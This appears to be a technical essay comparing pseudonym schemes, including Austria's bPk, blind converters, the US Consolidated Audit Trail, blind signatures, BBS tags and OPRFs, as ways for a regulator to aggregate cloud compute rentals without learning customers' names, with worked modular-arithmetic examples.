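Overlapping periods could help with duties that depend on accumulated operations, but they would let the regulator track a customer as if it had a permanent code. Each pseudonym could last six months, with a new one starting every three months, so that every report carries two codes. Any project of up to three months would then fall entirely within at least one period. But each report would also show the regulator that its two codes belong to the same customer. The regulator could therefore link each code to the next and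 follow X for as long as it kept renting.

The providers could also let each project keep the code it started with. That works at A if A knows that the January computing continues a December project. But if X signs up with C only in January, C has no reason to use the December code unless X mentions the project.

### A different pseudonym at each provider

In the schemes so far, X has the same code everywhere during a period. If the providers keep that code in their records, anyone who steals the records of A and B can join them just as the regulator does. To prevent this, X can have different pseudonyms at A, at B and in the regulator's files. A converter, a party that can translate one domain's pseudonym into another's, links these pseudonyms when the regulator needs it.

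Camenisch and Lehmann's patent *Managing Unlinkable Identifiers for Controlled Privacy-Friendly Data Exchange* (2017) compares global and local identifiers. If everyone uses the same global identifier for a person, anyone can link that person's records. With local identifiers, each link has to go through a central authority, which can refuse. But the authority learns whom each request is about and may build up a sensitive record over time.

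### Austria's sector pseudonyms

Austria introduced a system of this kind for its whole population in 2004. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, describe how it works and propose a replacement. Each resident has a different pseudonym, called a bPk, in each sector of government, such as tax or health. A central authority computes it in two steps from the person's number in the residents' register:

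pseudonym = Hash(Encrypt(key, person number), sector)

The encryption prevents a dictionary attack, because nobody without the key can compute the input to the hash. The hash produces a separate code for each sector, and nobody can use one code to recover the encrypted number or derive another sector's code. Both algorithms are old: Triple DES for the encryption and SHA-1 for the hash. Cryptographers can now construct two inputs with the same SHA-1 output, which is a reason to replace SHA-1 but doesn't let anyone reverse a bPk.

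When a resident logs in to a public service, the service requests the resident's code for its sector from the authority. Agencies can also request codes when the resident isn't present, so they don't have to store names with their files. If a municipal office needs to send a case to the tax office, the authority gives it the person's tax-sector code in encrypted form. The municipal office attaches the encrypted code to the file, and only the tax office can decrypt it. Only the authority can convert one sector's code into another's.

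The authority can also identify the person behind a code, for instance after a false statement. It can't reverse the hash, so it must either compute residents' codes one by one until one matches, which is a lawful dictionary attack with its key, or look the code up in a table of all the codes it has issued.

Private companies have also been able to use the system since 2018, and the authority now receives more than 2.5 billion queries a year. If 100,000 compute customers each used five providers and needed a new code for each provider every month, a single issuer would receive six million queries a year, which it could easily handle. Each provider would correspond to one of Austria's sectors, and the regulator would have its own sector.

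### What Krenn and colleagues would change

Krenn and colleagues, who work at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, have four criticisms of the present system:

- An attack on the authority, or an ordinary fault, stops agencies and banks from getting codes.
- The authority learns who logs in to which service, when and how often. An intruder who could only read its data would still be able to build profiles of millions of people.
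- Residents can't take over the work themselves. An earlier Austrian citizen card gave people their encrypted number so that they could compute their own codes, but a service had no way to tell a genuine code from a random string.
- Nobody has published a precise definition of what the system should guarantee, or a proof that it does.

The first criticism matters less for compute customers than for patients, because a monthly report can wait a day for its pseudonym and a patient at a clinic may not be able to. The third criticism matters more, because a customer close to a threshold has a reason to give a false code.

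In the proposed system bPk#, the authority gives each user a secret exponent. The pseudonym comes from the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a 1976 method by which two parties compute the same number, each using their own secret and the other's public value. For example, modulo 23 with base 4, a user whose secret is 6 has the public value 4^6 = 2, and a service whose secret is 9 has the public value 4^9 = 13.

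- The user raises the service's public value to the user's own secret: 13^6 = 6.
- The service raises the user's public value to the service's own secret: 2^9 = 512, which is also 6.

The user's pseudonym at this service is therefore 6, and either party can compute it without asking the authority. In practice, only trusted bodies such as public agencies would receive their service's secret, preferably inside secure hardware that logs every use. Other services would have to get the code from the user.

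A service that can't compute the code needs to know that the user hasn't made it up, so the user adds a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user computed the code from a secret whose public value the authority has signed, and reveals nothing else. The user also sends that public value, encrypted so that only the authority can read it. The authority can therefore still identify users and translate codes between sectors.

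On a 2022 laptop processor, creating a pseudonym with its proof took an average of 4.94 milliseconds over 100 runs, and checking it took 7.61 milliseconds. At these speeds, computing time is no obstacle for companies that rent thousands of chips. The authority has to be trustworthy because it generates everyone's secrets. Krenn and colleagues chose this design partly because Austrian law requires a code for every resident from birth. Companies that register for a compute scheme could generate their own secrets instead.

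If the scheme were adapted to compute, X could calculate its pseudonym for the regulator and give it to A, B and C, which would check the accompanying proof and attach the pseudonym to their reports. No issuer would learn which providers X uses. But the proof shows only that some registered company made the pseudonym, so X could give C one made with a friendly company's secret. To prevent this, C, which knows its customer by name, should ask for a proof tied to X's public value. The providers would also all see the same pseudonym, so they could use it to compare their customer lists.

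An appendix to the paper describes how pseudonyms could change each period. The authority would sign each new public value together with a permanent identifier and the current period number. A user could then prove that an old and a new pseudonym belong to the same identifier without revealing the identifier, using roughly twice the computation. X could use such a proof to combine its December and January totals. X would be unlikely to do this voluntarily if the combined total exceeded the threshold, so the law would have to require a proof for every project still running when the period changes.

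### A converter that can't see whom it translates

Krenn and colleagues reduce how often anyone needs the central authority. Jan Camenisch and Anja Lehmann instead reduced what the authority, or converter, learns when it translates pseudonyms, in a scheme they presented at the security conference CCS in 2015. In a later version, *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms* (2017), they point out that an ordinary converter could exploit what it learns from requests and return false translations.

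According to Lehmann's lecture slides, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the converter has one secret key and a secret exponent for each database. It applies a keyed function to the customer's identifier, which gives a number in the group, and raises that number to the database's exponent. Suppose the keyed function gives 4 for X, and the secret exponents are 3 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 7 for the regulator.

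| Domain | Secret exponent | X's pseudonym | Converter raises it to the power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4^3 = 18 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4^5 = 12 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 4^2 = 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Regulator | 7 | 4^7 = 8 | – | – |

To convert A's pseudonym to the regulator's, the converter replaces the exponent 3 with 7 by raising 18 to the power 7/3. Exponents still count modulo 11, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, and the power is 7 × 4 = 28, or 6. For B, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 9, so the power is 7 × 9 = 63, or 8. The regulator receives all three reports under the code 8 and can add them up to get 11,000 accelerators. A has only 18 and can't compute 12 or 8 from it without the secret exponents.

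So far the converter sees the 18 and can recognise X. To prevent this, A encrypts the pseudonym with the regulator's public key before sending it. A uses ElGamal encryption, which works with the same kind of arithmetic.

1. The regulator chooses a secret, say 2, and publishes 4^2 = 16.
2. A picks a random number, say 5, and computes 4^5 = 12 and 16^5 × 18 = 16. It sends the pair (12, 16) to the converter.
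3. The converter raises both numbers to the power 6, which gives (9, 4), and passes them to the regulator.
4. The regulator raises the 9 to the power of its secret, 2, and gets 12. It then divides 4 by 12 and gets 8, because 8 × 12 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23.

The method works because raising both halves of the pair to a power raises the hidden pseudonym to the same power. The converter has turned 18 into 8 without seeing either number. The next month, A might pick the random number 1 and send (4, 12) instead. In a group of realistic size, the converter can't tell that both pairs contain the same pseudonym.

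The random number is essential. *CL15 Anonymous ID Mapping*, an online demonstration of the conversion, uses plain RSA encryption, which has no random number. It produces the right pseudonym, but the encrypted value for a given customer is the same every time. A converter that had created the pseudonyms could therefore use another dictionary attack to find out who each request was about, by encrypting every pseudonym and comparing the results with the requests.

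Even with proper encryption, the converter sees which provider sent each request and when. In the 2015 version, it also knows the identifiers when it creates the pseudonyms, so it knows from the beginning that X is a customer of A, B and C. Blind conversion is still important in a health system because it hides which patient a doctor is asking about. It would hide much less from a compute regulator's converter, since the regulator would probably have every customer's report translated every month. A 2017 version by Camenisch and Lehmann would help more here because the converter also creates the pseudonyms blindly.

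The 2017 version also lets people check who has been linking their data. Each conversion adds an encrypted entry to a public log that only the person concerned can read. In a compute scheme, X could use such a log to see when its reports had gone to the regulator. Lehmann estimates that a conversion takes each party about 50 milliseconds of computing. The log weakens the security guarantee. The 2015 scheme tolerates a converter that breaks the rules, while the version with the log assumes one that follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it sees.

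*The polymorphic eID scheme* (Verheul, 2019) describes a Dutch government design that uses the same property of ElGamal encryption to keep identities and pseudonyms private from the intermediaries between a login service and the website a citizen wants to use. Verheul wrote the paper at the interior ministry's digital services agency.

One remaining weakness for compute reports is that the regulator builds up a permanent record of X, because X's code in the regulator's files is always 8 as long as the regulator's exponent stays at 7. Lehmann's *ScrambleDB* avoids this by translating the records into new codes each time someone requests a join. If the converter used the exponent 10 for the next join, X would appear as 4^10 = 6, and the regulator couldn't link the 6 to the earlier 8 by comparing codes.

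This could also solve the problem of projects that run across two periods. The reports would stay in storage under codes that the regulator can't link, and the regulator would ask the converter to join December and January. X's 5.7 × 10^25 operations would then appear under one code, even though nobody had fixed that two-month period in advance. The converter would have to refuse overlapping joins, because if the regulator got December with January and then January with February, it could match the January amounts and follow X through all three months.

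## How US securities regulators link investors across brokers

US stock market regulators have the same problem as the regulator in the compute example. An investor can trade through several brokers, each broker can send orders to many exchanges, and no single firm sees everything the investor does. The regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which identifies each investor by the same code at every broker. Since 2020, the exchanges that run it have gradually removed investors' names and kept the code. The SEC decides on these changes in public, so its records also include arguments from people who think the system is unsafe.

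### Why regulators wanted one code

Regulators used to collect trading records from separate systems that were often late or incomplete, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026), its order of 13 January 2026 on customer data. They could not practically follow an order that brokers had split up, merged with others or passed from one market to another. Suppose a trader places large buy orders through one broker to push up the price of a share, and sells the same share through a second broker. Neither broker sees both the buying and the selling, so a regulator would have had to get customer records from both and compare them to discover the scheme.

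In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, to build a common database. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in the summer of 2020. The exchanges and FINRA own the system through a joint company, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. On 4 March 2025 the system took in more than a trillion records for the first time.

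A common code can also expose a customer who stays below a threshold at each firm. According to the CAT NMS Plan's specifications, the SEC counts anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times either amount in a month, as a "large trader" who must register with it directly. Someone who buys 1.2 million shares through each of two brokers on the same day passes the daily threshold, but neither broker can tell. A regulator can use the audit trail to add up the trades under one code. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group that deals with brokers' reporting systems, argued in 2025 that the audit trail had made some of the older large-trader rules redundant. The SEC replied that it would not take up those rules at that time.

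### From a tax number to a customer code

The CAT NMS Plan's *CAIS Transformed Identifiers Creation and File Submissions Webinar* (2021) explains how to make the codes in two steps.

1. The broker runs the customer's tax number through SHA-256 and gets a 64-character result, the Transformed Identifier. For the Social Security number 999-99-9999, a made-up example, it begins 1438887c12c5. Every broker gets the same result for the same number, because the function has no key.
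2. The broker sends the Transformed Identifier to an isolated part of the audit trail, the CCID Subsystem. If the identifier is new, the subsystem gives it a random code, the CAT Customer ID. If the identifier has come in before, from this broker or another, the subsystem uses the existing code.

Regulators use the customer ID, which brokers never see. If the trading records contained the broker's hash instead, anyone with a copy of the records and an investor's tax number could hash the number and find all of that investor's trades. The customer ID prevents this because it is a random code. A broker that obtained stolen trading data could not use its clients' tax numbers to find their trades at other brokers.

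The broker also has to report which account belongs to which customer without putting the hash and the account details in the same place, so it sends two files, each to a separate system. Suppose Company X opens a brokerage account and lets an outside adviser trade in it.

| | Identifiers file | Account file |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | CCID Subsystem | Reference Data Subsystem |
| Record 1 | Hash of X's employer number | Holder of account K-70 |
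| Record 25 | Hash of the adviser's Social Security number | May trade on account K-70 |

Only the record numbers connect the two files. The CCID Subsystem replaces each hash with a customer code and sends the code and its record number to the system that contains the accounts, which never receives the hashes. That system attaches the codes to account K-70, and every day the operator adds them to the trading records for that account. "K-70" is itself a substitute, because brokers must not report a customer's real account number. According to the webinar, a broker that sent one file had 60 minutes to send the other, or the system rejected the submission.

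Compute providers could use the same layout, listing both X and X's ultimate parent under a single rental, each with its own role and code.

The specifications also cover tax numbers that change, for instance after a merger. The broker then reports the old hash with the new one, so that regulators can see the customer is the same. If the old number was a typing error, the broker must instead report a correction and leave the two hashes unlinked, because the wrong number may belong to somebody else.

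### How the names left the system

Under the original plan, brokers would have sent Social Security numbers, names, addresses, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC cut the list in four decisions.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | Brokers may leave out individuals' Social Security numbers and dates of birth, and all account numbers |
| 10 February 2025 | Brokers may leave out names, addresses and birth years of individuals with a US tax number |
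| 13 January 2026 | Brokers stop reporting names, addresses and birth years for everyone, including companies and foreigners, and companies' employer numbers in readable form. The operator must delete the details it has stored |
| 27 March 2026 | Brokers stop reporting LEIs in readable form and large-trader numbers |

The two-step code dates from the 2020 decision. According to the SEC's exemption order (2020), the heads of information security at the exchanges and the audit trail designed the code with experts from brokerage firms. They wanted to avoid storing investors' Social Security numbers in one place, because thieves could use them to impersonate people.

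The 2025 exemption was voluntary, and many brokers kept sending names. By September of that year, only about 12% of customer records contained dummy values in place of the personal details. In January 2026 the SEC ordered brokers to stop sending these details, reasoning that hackers had become more capable and that regulators could get names from brokers when needed. It also dropped readable employer numbers, partly because they have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, and a broker could enter a person's Social Security number in that field by mistake.

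Cost was another reason to stop storing names. The customer database accounted for about $33 million of the audit trail's estimated $156 million operating costs in 2025. The exchanges expect to save $7 million to $9 million a year by no longer storing and searching names, after spending about $5 million on the change. They provisionally plan to delete old names 9 to 12 months after moving and checking the remaining data, so some names may still be in the system in December 2026.

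Errors in the codes are harder to find without names. If a clerk swaps two digits in a Social Security number, the result is usually another possible number, and the system accepts its hash. The investor then has two codes, or shares one with a stranger. A regulator could have noticed the error by searching for the investor's name. The SEC believes that such errors are rare for US customers but sees a greater risk with foreigners, who may show one broker a passport and another a residence card. Trades by foreigners still carry a marker, but a regulator who knows one of a foreign customer's codes can't use it to find the others.

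### How a regulator still gets a name

A customer code leads to the customer's accounts, and each account to the broker that reported it. The regulator asks that broker who the customer is, and needs to ask only one even if the customer uses several. SEC staff say this can take materially longer than looking up a name in the database but generally doesn't delay investigations much. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the January order because it expected the change to make it harder for the SEC to identify wrongdoers.

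The FIF supported the order but warned that regulators usually request names through Electronic Blue Sheets, an older reporting system that contains Social Security numbers in plain text. Regulators will use that system more often if the audit trail contains fewer names. The SEC has urged the exchanges and brokers to build a safer way to answer such requests, but the January order doesn't require one.

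A regulator who already has a customer's tax number doesn't need to ask a broker, because the query tool converts the number into the customer code, which the regulator can use to retrieve the trades. This is a dictionary attack with a single guess, and the rules allow it. Listed American companies are especially easy to look up this way because their employer numbers are public. The code therefore does little to hide them from a regulator, though staff must apply separately for access to the customer database and the system logs their queries.

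An informant may accuse someone of insider trading without knowing the person's tax number or broker, leaving the regulator with only a name. The regulator could once have searched for that name, but may now have to ask a large number of brokers, most of which have never dealt with the person. The SEC accepts that this can be impractical.

### The dispute over the broker's hash

The FIF's main technical objection was that the operator keeps the hashes brokers send. Anyone who obtained them could recover the Social Security numbers with a dictionary attack. The FIF asked the exchanges to stop storing the hashes in their present form, but it didn't want the SEC to delay the order to make this change.

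The exchanges gave two answers, and the SEC accepted both. First, the hashes are in an isolated database, and only a few approved employees of the operator can get temporary access, strictly to fix operational problems. Second, linking would fail without the stored hashes, because the operator couldn't tell whether a newly reported hash already had a customer code and would give the same investor a new code every time.

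The FIF is right that the hashes are reversible. The SEC says in a footnote to the same order that the operator can "trivially determine" the hashes of all valid Social Security numbers, so hashing doesn't hide the numbers from the operator. The operator needs this ability to reject impossible numbers, such as 123-45-6789, because it receives them only as hashes. Keeping the hashes in an isolated database protects the numbers from regulators, brokers and anyone who breaks into only the trading database, but a thief who reached the isolated database could recover nearly every Social Security number in it within minutes.

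The exchanges' second answer is correct for the system they built, but other designs are possible. The customer codes are random, so the operator needs a stored table to find the code for a given hash, but the table doesn't have to contain the hashes. The operator could put each incoming hash through a keyed function and store only the result next to the customer code. It would still find the existing code whenever the same hash arrived, and a thief who copied the table without the key couldn't recover any tax numbers. Someone with both could, so the operator would have to keep the key elsewhere, preferably in hardware that limits how often anyone can use it.

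A compute regulator could avoid this dispute by using a keyed function from the start. The audit trail had to work for thousands of brokers, and an unkeyed hash is easy to distribute because there is no key to keep secret. That advantage matters much less with a few dozen cloud providers.

### The dispute over permanent codes

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and investment banks, objected to the customer code itself. Once a regulator knows who is behind a code, it can follow that investor's trading indefinitely, even without any sign of wrongdoing, and can see trades unrelated to its reason for identifying the investor.

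The SEC answered that the audit trail's rules on security, access and logging are meant to stop regulators from using the codes for anything but regulation. The New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges went further, writing that the codes contain no personal information and "therefore pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk".

The exchanges' claim is wrong, because a regulator can turn a code into a name with one request to a broker. The SEC's answer is more careful, but it addresses what regulators are allowed to do, and SIFMA's point was about what they are able to do. A log can reveal an unjustified lookup if someone checks it, but the official will still know whose code it is. "Regulation" is also a broad purpose, since it includes routine market surveillance. The audit trail keeps data for six years, so an official who learns a name today may also be able to see years of earlier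 trades.

Changing the codes every quarter would limit this. It would also make manipulation that continues for many months harder to detect, so the SEC could reasonably decide that a permanent code is worth the loss of privacy. A compute regulator whose threshold counts hardware at one moment would have less reason to use permanent codes.

### A lapse at the SEC and a plan for direct control

In July 2026 a report by the SEC's internal watchdog gave the critics a new argument. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes how an SEC employee, since retired, opened the enforcement division's case files from home without permission and let her adult son look at them. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The American Securities Association, another group of brokers and financial advisers, responded by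 calling on the SEC to abolish individual customer codes, noting that the audit trail must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once.

The files were in the SEC's case management system, not in the audit trail, so the incident isn't evidence of how well the audit trail keeps out intruders. It is relevant to the SEC's reply to SIFMA, which relies on officials obeying the rules on access, because this SEC employee ignored them. The customer code never changes, so if someone similarly leaked it together with the investor's name, anyone with access to the trading data could keep using it.

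On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the system in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA supports the proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). SIFMA had already asked for such a change, blaming the present arrangement for cost overruns and poor governance.

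The proposal would weaken the separation between the party that makes the codes and the parties that read them. That separation is already incomplete, because FINRA owns the operator and also uses the data. But the SEC, the most powerful reader, doesn't currently run the database that connects brokers' hashes to customer codes. If the SEC took over the whole system without changing the design, it would control that database, and the isolation that the exchanges cited in their reply to the FIF would depend on the SEC's own internal rules.

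SEC officials could also identify investors more easily without anyone outside the agency noticing. At present, an official who has only a code must ask a broker for the name, and the broker has a record of the request. An official with access to the stored hashes could recover the tax number directly. If the SEC hired a contractor to run the isolated database, the contractor would be working for the agency whose access it was supposed to limit. A keyed function would help more, provided an organisation independent of the SEC held the key.

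SIFMA's support is a little surprising, since the change would not address its complaint that regulators can follow an investor forever. However, its members currently help pay for the audit trail.

### What carries over to compute

Much of the design would work for cloud providers. Competing firms report on the same customers, a separate system assigns the codes, and the regulator adds up the reports without needing names. X's three providers could each send a hashed registration number to the code issuer and the number of accelerators to the regulator, using matching record numbers. The regulator could then ask any of the three for the name. The audit trail also mainly covers institutions rather than private individuals. Companies, funds and other institutions accounted for about 89% of US share trading by value in the second quarter of 2025.

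A compute system would be much smaller than the audit trail, which covers more than four million legal entities as well as individual investors. The companies that rent thousands of accelerators may number in the hundreds, so a customer would be easier to recognise from the amounts it rents, whatever code the regulator uses. But a small system is also easier to check for wrongly assigned codes. The SEC considers a full search for them in the audit trail prohibitively complex and costly, whereas a compute issuer's staff could review every large customer with the providers once a year. The issuer could also use slower, more private cryptography, because it would process perhaps a few thousand reports a month.

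The audit trail's dependence on national tax numbers is a bigger obstacle. Nearly all US companies in the system have one, and only about 3% of the companies are foreign, so the SEC can tolerate some foreign customers having several codes. A compute regulator that copied the audit trail unchanged would link American start-ups reliably. But it would do a poor job of linking many of the foreign companies that the Commerce Department's rule targets, unless it also told providers exactly which identifier to collect from each foreign customer.

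## Blind signatures and other ways to issue pseudonyms unseen

An issuer that computes every pseudonym sees which company rents from which cloud. If it secretly kept a year of requests, it would have the kind of central database that a regulator would use pseudonyms to avoid.

Brandão, Christin and Danezis (2015), in *A Public Comment on NCCoE's White Paper on Privacy-Enhancing Identity Brokers*, raised the same objection to a US government plan for logging citizens in to online services. A broker would sit between the website and the organisation that vouches for the user, so that neither could identify the other. But the broker could link a user's pseudonyms across websites, and Brandão and colleagues feared that this would allow undetectable mass surveillance. They wanted a broker that could not tell whether any two logins came from the same person. In a compute scheme, the issuer should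 likewise be unable to tell whether A and B are asking about the same company, though the regulator must be able to see that their reports match.

Customers can get a blind signature or a certified secret from the issuer and take it to their providers themselves. Alternatively, the providers can send the issuer disguised identifiers.

### Signing a message without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum presented the blind signature in 1982 as a way to make electronic payments private. A bank signs a digital banknote without seeing its serial number. When a shop deposits the note, the bank can tell that it is genuine but not which customer withdrew it. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) hoped for a payment system that would protect privacy and also address criminal uses of money, two aims that a compute regulator shares. The paper didn't show that such signatures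 could exist, but *Blind Signature System* (Chaum, 1984) gave working functions and proved that they hide the message however much computing power the signer has.

The usual version is based on RSA, a signature system in which the signer publishes a number N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives back the original number. The signature on a message m is m^d, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power e. To get a signature without showing m, the customer first multiplies it by a disguise:

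1. The customer picks a random blinding factor r and sends m × r^e.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives m^d × r^(e×d), or m^d × r.
3. The customer divides by r and is left with the signature m^d.

Suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. Company X has the message 5 and picks the blinding factor 2.

- X computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33, and sends the 7.
- The issuer computes 7^7 = 823,543, which is 28, and returns the 28.
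- X divides 28 by 2 and gets the signature 14.
- Anyone can check that 14^3 = 2,744, which is 5.

The issuer sees only the 7, which could have come from other messages. If X's message had been 8 and its blinding factor 14, X would also have sent 7, because 14^3 is 5 modulo 33 and 8 × 5 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. Every message that shares no factor with 33 has a blinding factor that would produce 7.

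This works well for banknotes, because the bank shouldn't be able to tell that two notes came from the same customer. But it prevents the regulator from linking a customer's rentals. If X gets a new blind-signed token for each rental, the reports from A, B and C will contain three valid tokens that look unrelated, and X will appear to be three smaller customers.

### One code per customer per quarter

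To make the reports match, the issuer can sign just one code for each company in each pseudonym period, and the company can use that code everywhere.

1. X picks a long random code and blinds it.
2. X shows the issuer its registration documents. The issuer checks that X hasn't already had a code this quarter, signs the blinded code and ticks X off its list.
3. X unblinds the signature and gives it, with the code, to A, B and C.
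4. Each provider checks the signature and puts the code on its report.

The issuer has a list of registered companies but doesn't know their codes or their providers. Even if it compared files with the regulator, nothing except perhaps the timing would connect X to its code. Chaum made the same claim about a bank that conspires with a shop. Keyed pseudonyms don't have this protection.

The issuer can't read what it signs, so it can't check that a code is for the right quarter. It can instead use a new signing key each quarter, so the key shows which quarter the code belongs to.

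The simple arithmetic above also has a flaw that would let X get around the limit of one code. X has the signature 14 on the message 5. If X multiplies 14 by itself, it gets 196, which is 31 modulo 33. Because 31^3 is 25 modulo 33, X now has a valid signature on 5 × 5 = 25, and so has two codes from one visit to the issuer. *RSA Blind Signatures*, an October 2023 specification by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, prevents this by hashing and padding the message before the customer blinds it. The specification cites a proof that a customer who has received n signatures can't produce n + 1, provided that a certain problem related to RSA is hard to solve.

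A bare code is also easy to copy. X could borrow one from a small company, W, and use it at C, or a dishonest employee at A could pass X's code to somebody else. If X loses its code, the issuer can't look it up, so the issuer has to turn X away until the next quarter or give it a second code.

### A certified secret and a tag that repeats

These problems are easier to handle if the customer has a secret number x that it never shows to anyone. The issuer certifies x without learning it, and the customer computes its pseudonym, or tag, for each period:

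tag = Hash(period)^x

Everyone who hashes "fourth quarter of 2026" gets the same member of the group, so X's tag is the same at every provider during that quarter. The customer adds a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has certified the x in the exponent. For example, in the modulo-23 group, the fourth quarter might hash to 3 and the next quarter to 8.

| Customer | Secret x | Tag, fourth quarter of 2026 | Tag, first quarter of 2027 |
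|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3^6 = 16 | 8^6 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 3^9 = 18 | 8^9 = 9 |
| Z | 4 | 3^4 = 12 | 8^4 = 2 |

The regulator receives all three reports on X under tag 16 and can add them up.

The hash has to be unpredictable. In this tiny group, 8 equals 3^10, so the regulator could raise X's old tag to the tenth power and get X's new tag, 13. In a group of realistic size, the regulator couldn't find that exponent.

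A current design of this kind uses BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who described the original scheme in 2004. A BBS signature covers several messages. Its holder can prove it has the signature while showing only some of the messages, and nobody can tell just from two proofs whether they came from the same signature. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, add a repeating tag to these proofs. They call the label that goes into the hash a context, and it can be a quarter, a provider's name, or anything else the two sides agree on.

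X and the issuer create the secret together. X picks a random number, say 2, and sends it in a commitment, which hides the number from the issuer and prevents X from changing it later. The issuer picks its own random number, say 4, and adds it to X's number by multiplying the commitment by a public value raised to the power 4. It signs the result and tells X the 4. X's secret is now 6, and the issuer knows only the 4. If a thief steals X's 2 and applies for a credential with it, the issuer will add a different number, so the thief can't copy X's tags. When X's credential needs renewing, the issuer can add the same 4 again so that X keeps its tags.

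Kalos and Bernstein's draft gives an invented example that closely resembles the compute problem. A company licensed to buy hazardous chemicals uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so the vendors can't fix prices together or work out a secret formula from everything it buys. The vendors must report every sale to a monitor, which watches for hoarding. The buyer has to give the secret behind its pseudonyms to the monitor, and to nobody else, so that the monitor can link the reports.

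For compute, each provider would be a context. If the provider names "A", "B" and "C" hash to 3, 8 and 13, X's tags are 16, 13 and 6. A regulator that has X's secret can compute all three tags and add up X's accelerators. The providers can't use the tags to compare their customer lists.

But the secret would also give the regulator a permanent code for X, since the regulator could use it to compute X's tag for any provider at any time. X would also have a reason to withhold its secret or send a false one. The draft says only that the buyer would be required to reveal the secret. In a compute scheme, the providers would need a way to check that X had revealed the right one, perhaps a proof that X had encrypted it for the regulator.

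### Second credentials and borrowed ones

A company with two secrets could split its accelerators between two tags. The issuer therefore needs a list of companies that already have a credential, so it can refuse a second request. For a corporate group, the issuer could give one credential to the ultimate parent and let the subsidiaries use the same secret. X's subsidiary would then show C the same tag that X shows A and B.

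This moves the work of matching companies from dozens of providers to one issuer. A and C no longer need to hold the same registration number for X, because X supplies the common tag. The issuer still has to notice if one foreign company applies twice with different documents, but it can compare the documents and telephone the company. This seems to me the strongest argument for credentials for customers without a common identifier.

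In Kalos and Bernstein's scheme, customers can hold a list of secret numbers instead of one, as protection against a future quantum computer that could recover the exponents from the tags. With a single secret, every tag has the same exponent, so such a computer could link them all. With two secrets, s and t, the exponent is s + t × z, where z is a number computed from the context, so the exponents for different contexts lie on a straight line. Any two points lie on some line, so two tags reveal nothing, but a third would show whether all three belong together. In general, a customer needs as many secrets as it will have tags, or 40 for quarterly tags over ten years. If customers could choose how many of their secrets to use each time, they could make several valid tags for one quarter. Kalos and Bernstein prevent this by having the issuer's signature fix the length of the list and the provider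 check that the customer has used all of it.

Lending is harder to prevent, because W's secret is certified and X can use it at C. Krenn and colleagues mention that Germany's identity cards store the holder's secret on the card. Such hardware makes a secret harder to copy, but W could still let X's staff use the card.

As with bPk#, C can defend itself by tying the proof to the customer it knows by name. With a BBS signature, the issuer can sign the company's secret and registration number together, and C can insist on seeing the number when it checks the tag. X would then have to pose as W in C's contracts and invoices too. W would also take a risk, because the regulator would count X's accelerators as W's.

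X can make a second proof for the regulator without showing the registration number. BBS proofs can be tied to extra text, such as "3,000 accelerators at C, December 2026". The regulator could then check that the holder of the tag had agreed to that figure, and C couldn't attach X's tag to another customer's rental.

### Letting the provider ask blindly

Credentials require the customer's cooperation, but a provider can use an oblivious keyed function to obtain a pseudonym without it. The provider inputs the customer's identifier and the issuer inputs the key. The issuer learns neither the identifier nor the pseudonym.

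Suppose X's registration number hashes to 4 and the issuer's key is 7. A picks the blinding exponent 3.

1. A computes 4^3, which is 18 modulo 23, and sends the 18.
2. The issuer computes 18^7, which is 6, and returns the 6.
3. A raises the 6 to the fourth power, which undoes its blinding exponent of 3, and gets 8.

The pseudonym 8 equals 4^7, which the issuer would have computed if A had sent it the 4 directly. If B picks the blinding exponent 5, it sends 12, receives 16 and also ends up with 8. The issuer has seen 18 and 12 and can't tell that they concern the same company, so the scheme meets the demand that Brandão and colleagues made of the login broker. The issuer still sees how many requests each provider makes and when. Providers could send their requests in quarterly batches so that a new request doesn't coincide with a new contract.

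*Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, published by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues in December 2023, specifies this method. In that version, the provider hashes the 8 together with the identifier as a last step. A converter couldn't translate the resulting code by raising it to a power, so a scheme that needs a converter would have to leave out this hash.

A dishonest issuer could help X by using a different key for C's requests. X's code at C would then differ from its code at A and B, and nobody would notice, because all the codes look random. Davidson and colleagues describe a version in which the issuer proves that it used the right key. The issuer first publishes 2^7, which is 13, as its public key. After returning the 6 to A, it proves that the same exponent turns 2 into 13 and 18 into 6. Slightly simplified, the proof works like this:

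1. The issuer picks a random number, say 2, and computes 2^2 = 4 and 18^2, which is 2.
2. It hashes these two results with the other numbers in the exchange to get a challenge, say 3.
3. It computes the response 2 − 3 × 7 = −19, which is 3 modulo 11, and sends A the challenge and the response.
4. A computes 2^3 × 13^3, which is 4, and 18^3 × 6^3, which is 2. These are the issuer's two results from step 1, so A gets the same challenge when it hashes them.

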